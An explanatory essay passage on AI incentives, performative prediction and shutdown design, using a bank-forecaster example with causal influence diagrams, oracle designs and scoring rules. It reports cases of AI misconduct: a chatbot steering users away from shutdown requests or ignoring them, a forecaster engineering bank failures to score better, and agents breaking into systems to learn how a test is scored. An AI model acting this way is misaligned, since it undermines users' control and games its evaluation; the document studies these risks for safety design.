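They used the estimates to build a mixed objective rather than a path-specific one. It rewarded the recommender for engagement as judged by the user's actual preferences, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with random content. With ordinary training for long-term engagement, a recommender scored 7.49 by users' actual preferences and −0.08 by their initial ones. With the mixed objective, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The control incentive remains because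 the objective still depends partly on preferences the recommender influences, but the other two terms counteract it.

The second assumption is that the delicate variable is stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do harm by influencing it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues show how this can fail in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not it has an incentive to do so.

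The bank isn't stable in this sense either. Under the path-specific score with "survival" as the default, the forecaster follows the audit and still brings down 7 sound banks in every 100. This doesn't improve its score, which counts those 7 forecasts as mistakes, but the banks still fail. If publishing the forecast causes the failures, removing the incentive reduces the number of sound banks that fail from 70 to 7, and only sealing the forecast reduces it to zero.

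How stable people's opinions are may depend partly on how they respond to influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who know that content influences them and consume less of it in response. In their model, such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions and still get some benefit from the platform. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be reasonable to assume for political preferences, which already withstand influence from many directions, but they say it is hard to prove for any system.

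### Control incentives and intent

A forecaster's control incentive on a bank's failure resembles an intention to make the bank fail, but formal definitions of intent use a different test. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) hold a variable at the value that the agent's action gives it and check whether some other action would then be at least as good. If so, affecting that variable was the agent's reason for acting. If several variables must be held fixed to make another action as good, the agent intends to affect all of them, provided none of them is unnecessary.

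Ward and colleagues illustrate the idea with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car's destruction were guaranteed.

The test for a control incentive keeps the decision and changes the variable, whereas the test for intent does the reverse. Ward and colleagues prove that the same path test applies to both, so a diagram allows intent to cause an outcome only if a path runs from the decision through that outcome to the score. The two can still differ, because a control incentive depends on how the world works and on every optimal policy, while intent depends on the agent's beliefs and on the policy it follows. A forecaster that believed nobody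 read its forecasts couldn't intend to cause a bank run, even if depositors were reading every one.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about which outcomes an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say an agent intends the best of the outcomes it thinks possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies still intended a cure. Ward and colleagues object that this can include outcomes the agent has no power over. If a recommender earned most when a user fell asleep with the app running, it would count as intending that outcome even if it couldn't affect the user's sleep. Under their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if it believes its decision causes that outcome.

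The published forecast exposes a gap in both definitions. If the bank were guaranteed to fail, no other policy would do as well as announcing failure, because announcing survival would be wrong. By the usual test, the forecaster therefore doesn't intend the bank to fail. This seems to be the wrong answer for a forecaster that succeeds by causing failures, and it arises because the announcement both causes the outcome and has to match it.

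Carey proposes a second kind of intent, which is present when the chosen policy would do no better than an alternative if it lost only its control over the variable. If the bank's fate were what it would have been after an announcement of "survival", always announcing failure would score 0.30, less than the 0.70 from always announcing survival. The policy owes its whole advantage to its control over the bank's fate, so by this test, unlike the first, the forecaster intends to influence it. Carey calls this subtractive intent, and the older kind additive, and notes that the subtractive kind is closer to a control incentive. The only difference in the formulas is that a control incentive requires the loss of control to change the score, while subtractive intent requires it to eliminate the policy's advantage over the alternative.

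## How tracking and steering combine over several decisions

A forecaster can track one variable and steer another with the same announcement. If a run brings down a sound bank only half the time, the forecaster should base its published forecast on the bank's condition, and it also gets part of its score by influencing the outcome. But at a single decision, no variable can have both a response incentive and a control incentive. This and a second result, which matters more when a system makes several decisions, both follow from the two path tests.

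### Two consequences of the path tests

A variable X cannot have both a response incentive and a control incentive for the same decision. A response incentive requires a directed path from X to the decision, and a control incentive requires a directed path from the decision to X. Together, these paths would form a loop, which a causal influence diagram cannot contain.

The second result is that any diagram that allows a response incentive on X also allows a positive value of control over X. A response incentive requires a directed path in the minimal reduction from X, through a requisite observation, to the decision. An observation is requisite only if it carries information about a part of the score that the decision can influence, so a directed path must also run from the decision to the score. As before, deleting nonrequisite links can't break this second path, because it starts at the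 decision. Together, the two paths lead from X to the score, which is all that value of control requires.

A system that should rely on some evidence might also gain from controlling what produces that evidence. Everitt and colleagues point out that the man who waters his lawn according to the weather forecast might value control over the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. Similarly, the bank forecaster would gain from preventing the software fault that turns reports of weakness into clean ones.

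This result is about what a diagram allows, so it doesn't hold for every set of numbers. If the audit were always right, the forecaster should still follow it, but control over the report would be worth nothing because the forecaster would already score 1.00. The converse doesn't hold either, since control over the outcome is worth 0.10 in the sealed forecast, even though the forecast can't respond to the outcome.

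By the first result, a decision can't influence anything it responds to, but an earlier decision by the same system might be able to.

### A thermostat and three other systems

Suppose a thermostat checks a room every ten minutes and switches the heater on or off. Between checks, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. Draughts and sunshine also shift the temperature unpredictably. At each check, the thermostat loses a point for each degree the room is above or below 20°C.

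If the room is at 19°C at nine o'clock, the heater should go on, and if it is at 21°C, the heater should stay off. The decision at nine therefore has a response incentive on the temperature at nine. It also has a control incentive on the temperature at ten past nine, because the room would be two degrees colder by then if the heater had stayed off. At ten past, the thermostat takes another reading and responds to the temperature that its previous decision helped to produce.

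"The temperature" therefore has both incentives, but only because the term refers to a series of variables. Drawing a separate node for the temperature at each check removes the loop. Each temperature after the first then has a control incentive at one decision and a response incentive at the next.

Without the draughts and sunshine, a thermostat that knew the starting temperature could follow a fixed schedule and never take a reading. A sprinkler on a timer follows such a schedule. Its owner picks the setting that should keep the lawn greenest, and it waters at six every morning, even in the rain. The table compares four systems. It leaves out the score, which each system has an incentive to control whenever its decision affects it.

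| System | Response incentive on | Control incentive on |
|---|---|---|
| sealed forecaster with a 65% accurate audit | nothing | nothing |
| sealed forecaster with a 90% accurate audit | the bank's condition | nothing |
| sprinkler on a timer | nothing | the grass |
| thermostat | the temperature now | the temperature later |

The published forecaster that should always announce failure belongs with the sprinkler.

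### When an incentive depends on other decisions

The tests apply to a single decision, and Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend them. One is to treat the system's whole policy as one decision. For the thermostat, this means choosing a complete rule for the heater before the first reading. Every reading then comes after that decision, so no reading can have a response incentive. The thermostat therefore looks like the sprinkler, even though its rule depends on the temperature at every step. Everitt and colleagues note that this approach can't show which of the original decisions an incentive belongs to.

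The other way is to examine one decision at a time while holding the policies for the others fixed. The answer can then depend on which policies we hold fixed, as Carey shows with a combination lock that opens when both dials are at 9. A system sets one dial and then the other, and scores 1 if the lock opens. If it has set the first dial to 9, there is a control incentive on the position of the second. If it has set the first dial to 8, there is no such incentive, because the lock will stay shut wherever the second dial ends up.

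Carey therefore distinguishes incentives present under all optimal policies from those present under at least one. The incentive on the second dial is present under all of them, because every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9. Optimal policies are the relevant ones for a system that has finished training. For a system that may still be making mistakes, Carey applies the same distinction to all policies, including suboptimal ones. The incentive on the second dial is then present under some policies but not all.

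To rule out an incentive in all of these senses at once, we can treat every other decision as an ordinary variable and apply the single-decision test. Carey proves that if there is no suitable path under this test, the incentive is absent whatever the system does at its other decisions. The first result therefore also holds for systems that make many decisions, where no variable can have both incentives at the same decision.

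Tracking a variable can give a system a reason to steer it, if the system can act on the variable first. Suppose a system has a reason to respond to X in a later decision and can affect X through an earlier one. A directed path then runs from the earlier decision to X, then to the later decision, and then to the score. Such a path allows a control incentive on X at the earlier decision.

### Shutdown commands

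Designers want a system to respond to a shutdown command, but not to influence whether anyone gives it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use the example of a chatbot that maximises the time a user spends talking to it. It can shape the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop. If the user asks anyway, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions under which a system can be expected to do its user no harm overall:

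- **Obedience:** if the user requests shutdown, the system shuts down completely, along with any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the user requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off if the system stopped.
- **Caution:** the system behaves in such a way that shutting it down wouldn't be expected to leave the user worse off than some neutral level.

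The proof compares the system with one that always shuts down. Whenever the user should expect stopping to be better, a vigilant user asks the system to stop and an obedient system complies, so the two systems do equally well. Otherwise, letting the system continue is at least as good as stopping it. The system is therefore at least as good for the user as one that always shuts down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down does no expected harm.

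All three conditions are needed. A disobedient system can ignore a shutdown request, and a system that misleads its user may never receive one. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would cause a disaster, and then even a well-informed user wouldn't ask for it.

These conditions require more than doing what the user would want. Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 from talking to it and the other half lose 1, while shutting down is worth 0 to everyone. A chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them averages 0.5. Carey and Everitt also consider one that manipulates every user into requesting the opposite of what they would want, and then does the opposite of what they request. The two reversals cancel out, so it also averages 0.5. This chatbot tracks its users' wishes perfectly, but it steers their commands and then disobeys them. Users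 who cared about being obeyed could not get it to obey them.

Utility indifference is meant to remove the control incentive on the command by giving the system a compensating reward when the command arrives, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the command. But such a system plans as though the command will never come, so it has no reason to maintain a shutdown button or to avoid creating other systems that won't stop. Causal indifference improves on this by scoring each policy in two imagined cases, one in which someone has given the command and one in which nobody has. The system prepares for both cases but gains nothing from changing which one occurs.

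Neither method gives the system a reason to keep its user well informed. Warning the user that it is about to do something harmful would influence whether they ask it to stop, and an indifferent system gains nothing from that influence. Designers want the system to influence the command by telling the user what they need to know, but not through threats or deception, so "no control over the command" isn't quite the right goal.

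Another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, makes the user's welfare the system's objective and leaves the system to learn what the user values. The system then has a response incentive because the command is evidence of what the user wants. But if the system were already certain what the user wanted, the command would add nothing, just as the newspaper's summary adds nothing to the audit report. The command would then be nonrequisite, so the response incentive would disappear. That would be harmless if the system were right about the user, but a system that is confidently wrong may ignore the command when the user most needs it to obey. Carey and Everitt note that such systems can also ignore commands from users who don't always act rationally.

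Carey and Everitt propose their own algorithm, which pursues its task subject to all three conditions and will find a policy that meets them if one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what is good for the user. A designer who could specify that exactly could simply tell the system to pursue it, and would have much less need for a shutdown command. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as using AI advisers to debate whether a plan is good for the user, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the proof requires vigilance with certainty.

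### Paying for information

A system that can choose what to observe has another reason to steer. Suppose the sealed forecaster can order a second audit that is also 90% accurate, with errors independent of the first auditor's. The table shows what the two auditors would report for 1,000 banks.

| Reports | Weak banks | Sound banks | Best forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both find weakness | 243 | 7 | failure | 243 |
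| they disagree | 54 | 126 | survival | 126 |
| both find the bank sound | 3 | 567 | survival | 567 |

The forecaster is now right about 936 banks instead of 900, so its score rises from 0.90 to 0.936. If it must order the second audit before seeing the first report, that audit is worth ordering for any fee below 0.036.

Ordering the audit creates a directed path from the order to the second report, then to the forecast and then to the score. The forecaster has a control incentive on the second report, because it would lose 0.036 if it paid for the audit but received a blank page. The forecaster has no incentive to control the bank's condition, which the audit doesn't change. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish between controlling a variable to get better information and controlling it to affect the score directly. Here the forecaster steers the audit so that it can track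 the bank's condition.

An incentive can also be present under some optimal policies but not others. If the fee is exactly 0.036, ordering the audit and skipping it are equally good. A forecaster that orders the audit should respond to the second report, while one that skips it has no second report to respond to.

If the forecaster can read the first report before deciding, it should order a second audit only when the first finds weakness, because after a clean report it would announce survival whatever the second auditor found. The first auditor finds weakness in 340 of the 1,000 banks, and all 36 extra correct forecasts come from these banks. Each second audit is therefore worth up to about 0.106 correct forecasts. The decision to order a second audit now responds to the first report and controls the second, much as the thermostat responds to one temperature and controls the next.

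The forecaster could improve its forecasts by influencing the bank as well as by getting a better audit. Suppose that, for the same fee, it could arrange for a large depositor to withdraw so much money that the bank was certain to fail. It could then forecast failure and always be right, which would raise its score by 0.10, compared with 0.036 for the better audit. Sealing the forecast so that nobody reads it in time to react doesn't prevent this if the forecaster can take other actions first. The score rewards accuracy, whether the forecaster achieves it by learning about the bank or by making the bank's fate easier to predict.

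Designers often let systems choose their own evidence because it makes learning much more efficient. In active learning, a system chooses the examples it would learn the most from. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. Locating that point to within about 0.001 would take roughly a thousand examples chosen at random, but only ten if the system chooses each one to halve the remaining range. Similarly, a clinical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need.

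In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern generalises from such cases, arguing that acting also makes a system better at learning and inference, because it can choose which data to collect, what to compute and which experiments to run. This contradicts the assumption, common among people who favour tool AI, that a system can be just as intelligent without being able to act. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that weren't in the human games. In contrast, a system that learned only from recordings of random robot-arm movements might never see a successful grip.

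Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose only to answer questions, and that it can do better whenever acting helps. The economic argument for agents is that people usually want a job done rather than advice on how to do it, and that waiting for human approval slows a system down. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed.

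The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting won't help. It shows only that agents can do at least as well, not how much they gain. For the sealed forecaster, the second audit is worth 0.036, or nothing if the fee is higher than that. Everitt and colleagues add that extra information can lower a system's score when other agents are involved, because those agents may change their behaviour once they know the system has it.

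Gwern's examples also differ in what the system controls. Some actions, such as concentrating on one part of an image or choosing which stored examples to train on, give the system control over its own computation and needn't affect anyone else. Others act on the outside world, such as ordering an audit, which sends accountants into a bank. Both kinds can improve a system's answers, so evidence that internal actions help doesn't show that a useful system needs external ones.

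Learning how it is scored can be as valuable to a system as learning about its task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test. It concluded that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

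## Predictions that change what they predict

When a forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. This is performative prediction, in which announcing a prediction changes the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being spoken. Announcing a prediction can also make it false. If a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

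In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true, as the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. Suppose we plot the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it produces on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. Grunberg and Modigliani called forecasts that have no effect private and the others public, the same distinction as between the bank's sealed and published forecasts.

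Machine learning usually assumes that a model has no effect on the data it will be used on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a lender predicts that an applicant will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### Learning and steering

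A model's risk is its average loss on some set of data. For the bank forecaster, this is the share of forecasts that turn out wrong, or 1 minus the score. Let D(φ) be the data that arise while model φ is in use, and Risk(θ, D(φ)) the risk of another model θ on those data. What θ suffers once deployed is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this into two terms:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

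The first term, the learning term, measures how well θ fits the current data. The bracketed term, the steering term, measures the change in risk from moving the data. The identity holds for any model, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it shows that the risk can be lowered either by fitting the current data better or by moving the data.

Suppose the published forecaster currently follows the audit. The 34 banks whose failure it announces all fail, as do 3 weak ones that the audit missed, so 37 out of 100 banks fail. A rule that always announces failure would have been wrong about the 63 survivors, so its risk on these records is 0.63. But if the forecaster switched to that rule, no bank would survive and the risk would be 0. The steering term is −0.63, so the rule's perfect record comes entirely from changing which banks fail. The table gives the same calculation for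 all four rules, along with the rule that best fits the data each one produces.

| Rule | Learning term | Steering term | Risk when deployed | Best fit to its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follow the audit | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | follow the audit |
| always announce failure | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0 | always announce failure |
| always announce survival | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.30 | follow the audit |
| contradict the audit | 0.97 | −0.70 | 0.27 | always announce failure |

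The split depends on which data we start from. On records from before anyone published forecasts, following the audit has a learning term of 0.10. Its steering term is −0.07, because publishing the forecasts causes 7 sound banks that it wrongly predicted would fail to actually fail, which makes those forecasts correct. A developer could choose this rule purely because it fits the old records and still get the improvement from publication. So a negative steering term shows that a model's effect on the data makes its forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone, or any training process, chose the model for that effect.

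*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in the data about people by changing its model. The paper proves that this power limits how much the firm can gain by planning for its model's effects instead of just fitting existing data. The sealed forecaster has no performative power, while the published one can change the outcome for 70 banks in 100. If depositors barely listened to the published forecaster, it would gain little by planning for its forecasts' effects. Competition can also reduce performative power. In one of the paper's models, two firms offering interchangeable services are enough to bring it to zero.

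### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for a model that affects its own data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no alternative has a lower risk on the data that this model produces. In symbols, an optimal model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), and a stable model θ\* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ\*)).

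Stability is easier to check than optimality. A developer can collect data after deployment and see whether any other model would fit the data better. The developer generally can't tell from the same data whether the model is optimal, because the data don't include what would have happened with a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who never hears anything that challenges their beliefs.

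The two standards can give different answers even in very simple cases. Perdomo and colleagues imagine a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. The coin's bias would be μ without the prediction's influence, and ε is the strength of that influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one under squared error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

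If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.722 when X is 1, and this is the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.75, although the true probability is then only 0.725. Exaggerating is optimal because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected squared error slightly more than the inaccurate probability increases it. The net effect is a fall from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

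### Retraining the bank forecaster

When data change, developers often retrain their model on the latest records. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developer picks the model that best fits the most recent data, as if deploying that model would not change the data.

Suppose the bank forecaster first trains on records from before anyone published forecasts. The rule that best fits those records is to follow the audit. Once the forecaster uses this rule, every bank with a bad report fails, so the new records fit the rule even better. Retraining therefore leaves the rule unchanged, and the forecaster's accuracy stays at 0.97.

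Suppose instead that its developers start with records from a financial crisis in which nearly every bank failed, and the first version always announces failure. Every bank then fails. The new records contain only failures, so the retrained version keeps announcing failure, with an accuracy of 1.00. A forecaster that starts by contradicting the audit, perhaps because someone mislabelled the reports, also reaches an accuracy of 1.00 after one round of retraining.

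So following the audit and always announcing failure are both stable, and the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches. Training never rewards the forecaster for making banks fail. It only fits the forecasts to the data, which it treats as given, but it can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

An announcement of failure always comes true, so the forecaster's records can never count against it. They count against an announcement of survival only if more than half the banks that receive it fail. With an audit that is right 65% of the time, this never happens after either a good or a bad report, so all four rules are stable, even the one that contradicts the audit. If the audit were just a coin toss, a forecaster that followed it would find that every bank with a bad report failed, compared with 30% of the others, so its records would make a worthless audit look highly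 informative.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum, and the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models also lie close together. The coin meets these conditions. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and the distance to the stable value shrinks tenfold each time. The bank doesn't meet them, because the outcome changes abruptly when the announcement switches from survival to failure.

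### Calibrated forecasts and lost evidence

Forecasters often aim to be calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient algorithm can always find forecasts that are as close to calibrated as we like, even if outcomes respond abruptly to the forecasts. When there are two possible outcomes, such forecasts are also stable. But they can have almost the worst possible performative risk.

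In Perdomo's example, a forecast p of 0.5 or less makes the event's probability p + 0.01, and a higher forecast makes it p − 0.01. A forecaster that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the two errors cancel. Its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0, or always 1, would give a squared error of only 0.01.

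Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a setting has to steer the outcome. This follows if we judge predictors by performative risk, but the example shows a problem with that standard. If the event is a bank failure, 1 bank in 100 fails when the predictor announces 0 and 99 in 100 fail when it announces 1, yet both announcements have the same risk.

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, separate the two aims, using one loss for inaccurate forecasts and another for bad outcomes. Their method learns a model of how likely each outcome is after each possible announcement, and this model can be used to find a good rule for either aim. For the published forecast, the rule that minimises errors is to always announce failure, while the rule that minimises failures is to always announce survival. Learning such a model requires data in which the announcements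 were random. Collecting that data would be harmful, because announcing failure for a random half of the banks would bring down about 35 sound ones in every 100.

Without such an experiment, a published forecast can destroy the evidence needed to improve it. When the forecaster follows the audit, all 34 banks with bad reports fail, so the outcomes don't distinguish the 27 weak ones from the 7 that would have survived. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a general trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They prove upper bounds on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on the sample it trained on. These bounds generally grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

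Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training may then prevent the predicted unemployment. In a group of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816 had changed in some way two weeks later. Treating these changes as responses to predictions, they calculate with 95% confidence that a retrained model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Changes in people's data account for 0.29 of this, and the limited sample size for 0.01. For comparison, always predicting a 50% chance gives a loss of about 0.69.

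They also simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 people, assuming that everyone who received it found work. The bound on error rose as more people were trained. This means the guarantee became looser, not that they measured an increase in error. The records also don't show which predictions, if any, job centres used. They advise keeping the model that was fitted before any predictions had an effect, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond.

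### Learners that discover their influence

The retrained bank forecaster reaches a self-fulfilling forecast without comparing the effects of different announcements. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated when a learner would go further and shift its own data because this improved its performance. They distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that training reveals. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. Training reveals it if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up that behaviour.

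In their first test, a model had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. The model could cheat by predicting more than 0.5 for one number, which stopped the other from varying at the next step and made it easy to predict. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the models often learned to cheat, although the loss function hadn't changed. Gradient descent corrects each prediction against its own result, but selection between copies also favours those whose earlier predictions have made their current task easier.

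In the second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. Its training gave no weight to future rewards, so it was supposed to defect. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated the immediate value of cooperating.

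The researchers also simulated a news recommender in which articles changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. When equally accurate recommenders were compared, the training caused extra shift only in those above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't improve their accuracy by changing their users. The researchers tried to remedy this by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence mostly benefited another. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

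These were very small models in environments built to include the incentive, so we can't infer from the results how often larger systems behave this way, but the results do show that the training method can matter as much as the score. Later work has extended the concern to language models. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that a model could learn to search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Alternatively, a model trained only on historical data, where its predictions can't change anything, might apply what it has learned in a setting where it has information that they can affect outcomes.

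When a language model predicts its own behaviour, the predictor and its target are the same system. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how they would behave in nine behavioural tests and compared the answers with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Finetuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted. Because this change was a by-product of the finetuning, it isn't evidence that models alter their behaviour to make their predictions come true.

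### Forecasts that nobody reads

Hiding every forecast would prevent forecasts from influencing outcomes, but would also make them useless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a compromise they call a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. On a small, random share of occasions, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions, people read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. Because the oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer, its best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read it.

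*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second affects the score, so the oracle has no control incentive on the actual world. A bank forecaster of this kind would base its forecast on the audit, as it does when the forecast is sealed.

The main drawback is that the predictions people read answer a slightly different question, namely what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the company made its normal profit. If people read it, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the published ones. For a company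 with a normal profit of 6, the network should predict 6, but the company makes 7.8 if people read that prediction. The only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5.

The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only from erasures. If one forecast in 50 is erased, it takes about 5,000 forecasts to get 100 scored ones. People must also go without the answer when it is erased. If they ask a second oracle instead, the first may start to predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a design in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so no answers have to be withheld. The oracle's answers are then only as good as that model.

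As with a path-specific objective, removing the incentive to influence the bank doesn't remove the influence, and published forecasts of failure will still cause some sound banks to fail. The design is better suited to warnings, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. If the only reader is a regulator who can rescue banks, a forecast of failure can be useful because it prompts a rescue, even though the rescue makes the forecast wrong.

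Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of safe answers. This restriction is meant to stop a very capable system from writing a message that manipulates its readers. It wouldn't help with the bank, since the forecaster already has only two possible answers and can still make every bank fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking such an oracle questions where its answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

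### Scoring forecasts that have effects

Another approach is to let people read every forecast but change how it is scored. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster that can't affect the outcome gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Squared error is proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do affect the outcome. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes given that the forecast has been made. Such a forecast is a fixed point, like the place where the line crosses the diagonal in Simon's argument.

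One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that announces the probability p of a bank run. The actual probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

There are three honest forecasts: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. But if we score the AI by squared error, its best announcement is 1, even though the probability of a run is then only about 0.95. Announcing 1 gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. Like the optimal model of the coin, the AI exaggerates to make the outcome more predictable.

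A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule fails in some cases where forecasts do affect it. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, they can design a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the stakes then vary enormously, which they compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents when it is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast under squared error was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Chan's earlier *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022)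 presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but under narrower assumptions about how forecasts affect a yes-or-no outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing how the forecaster learns instead. In each round, it should treat the probabilities of the outcomes as fixed while choosing its forecast, and only then see how they have changed. This is the same as retraining, and under suitable conditions it leads to honest forecasts without giving the forecaster a preference between them. But it also doesn't favour the honest forecasts that lead to better outcomes. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that starts below 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends up at 0.9. Both final forecasts are honest, but a run is nine times as likely under the second.

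*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends making a separate forecast for each way people might react. The forecaster could announce the probability that the bank fails if depositors run and the probability that it fails if they don't, instead of announcing whether it will fail. After a clean audit, these probabilities are 1 and 0.05. Publishing them doesn't make either one wrong, because publication affects the bank only by causing or preventing a run.

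Even so, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't generally make correct forecasts the best policy. The forecaster could falsely announce that the bank will probably fail even without a run. Depositors would run, the bank would fail as the forecaster had predicted for a run, and the forecaster would get a perfect score. Nobody could check the false forecast, because it was about what would happen without a run.

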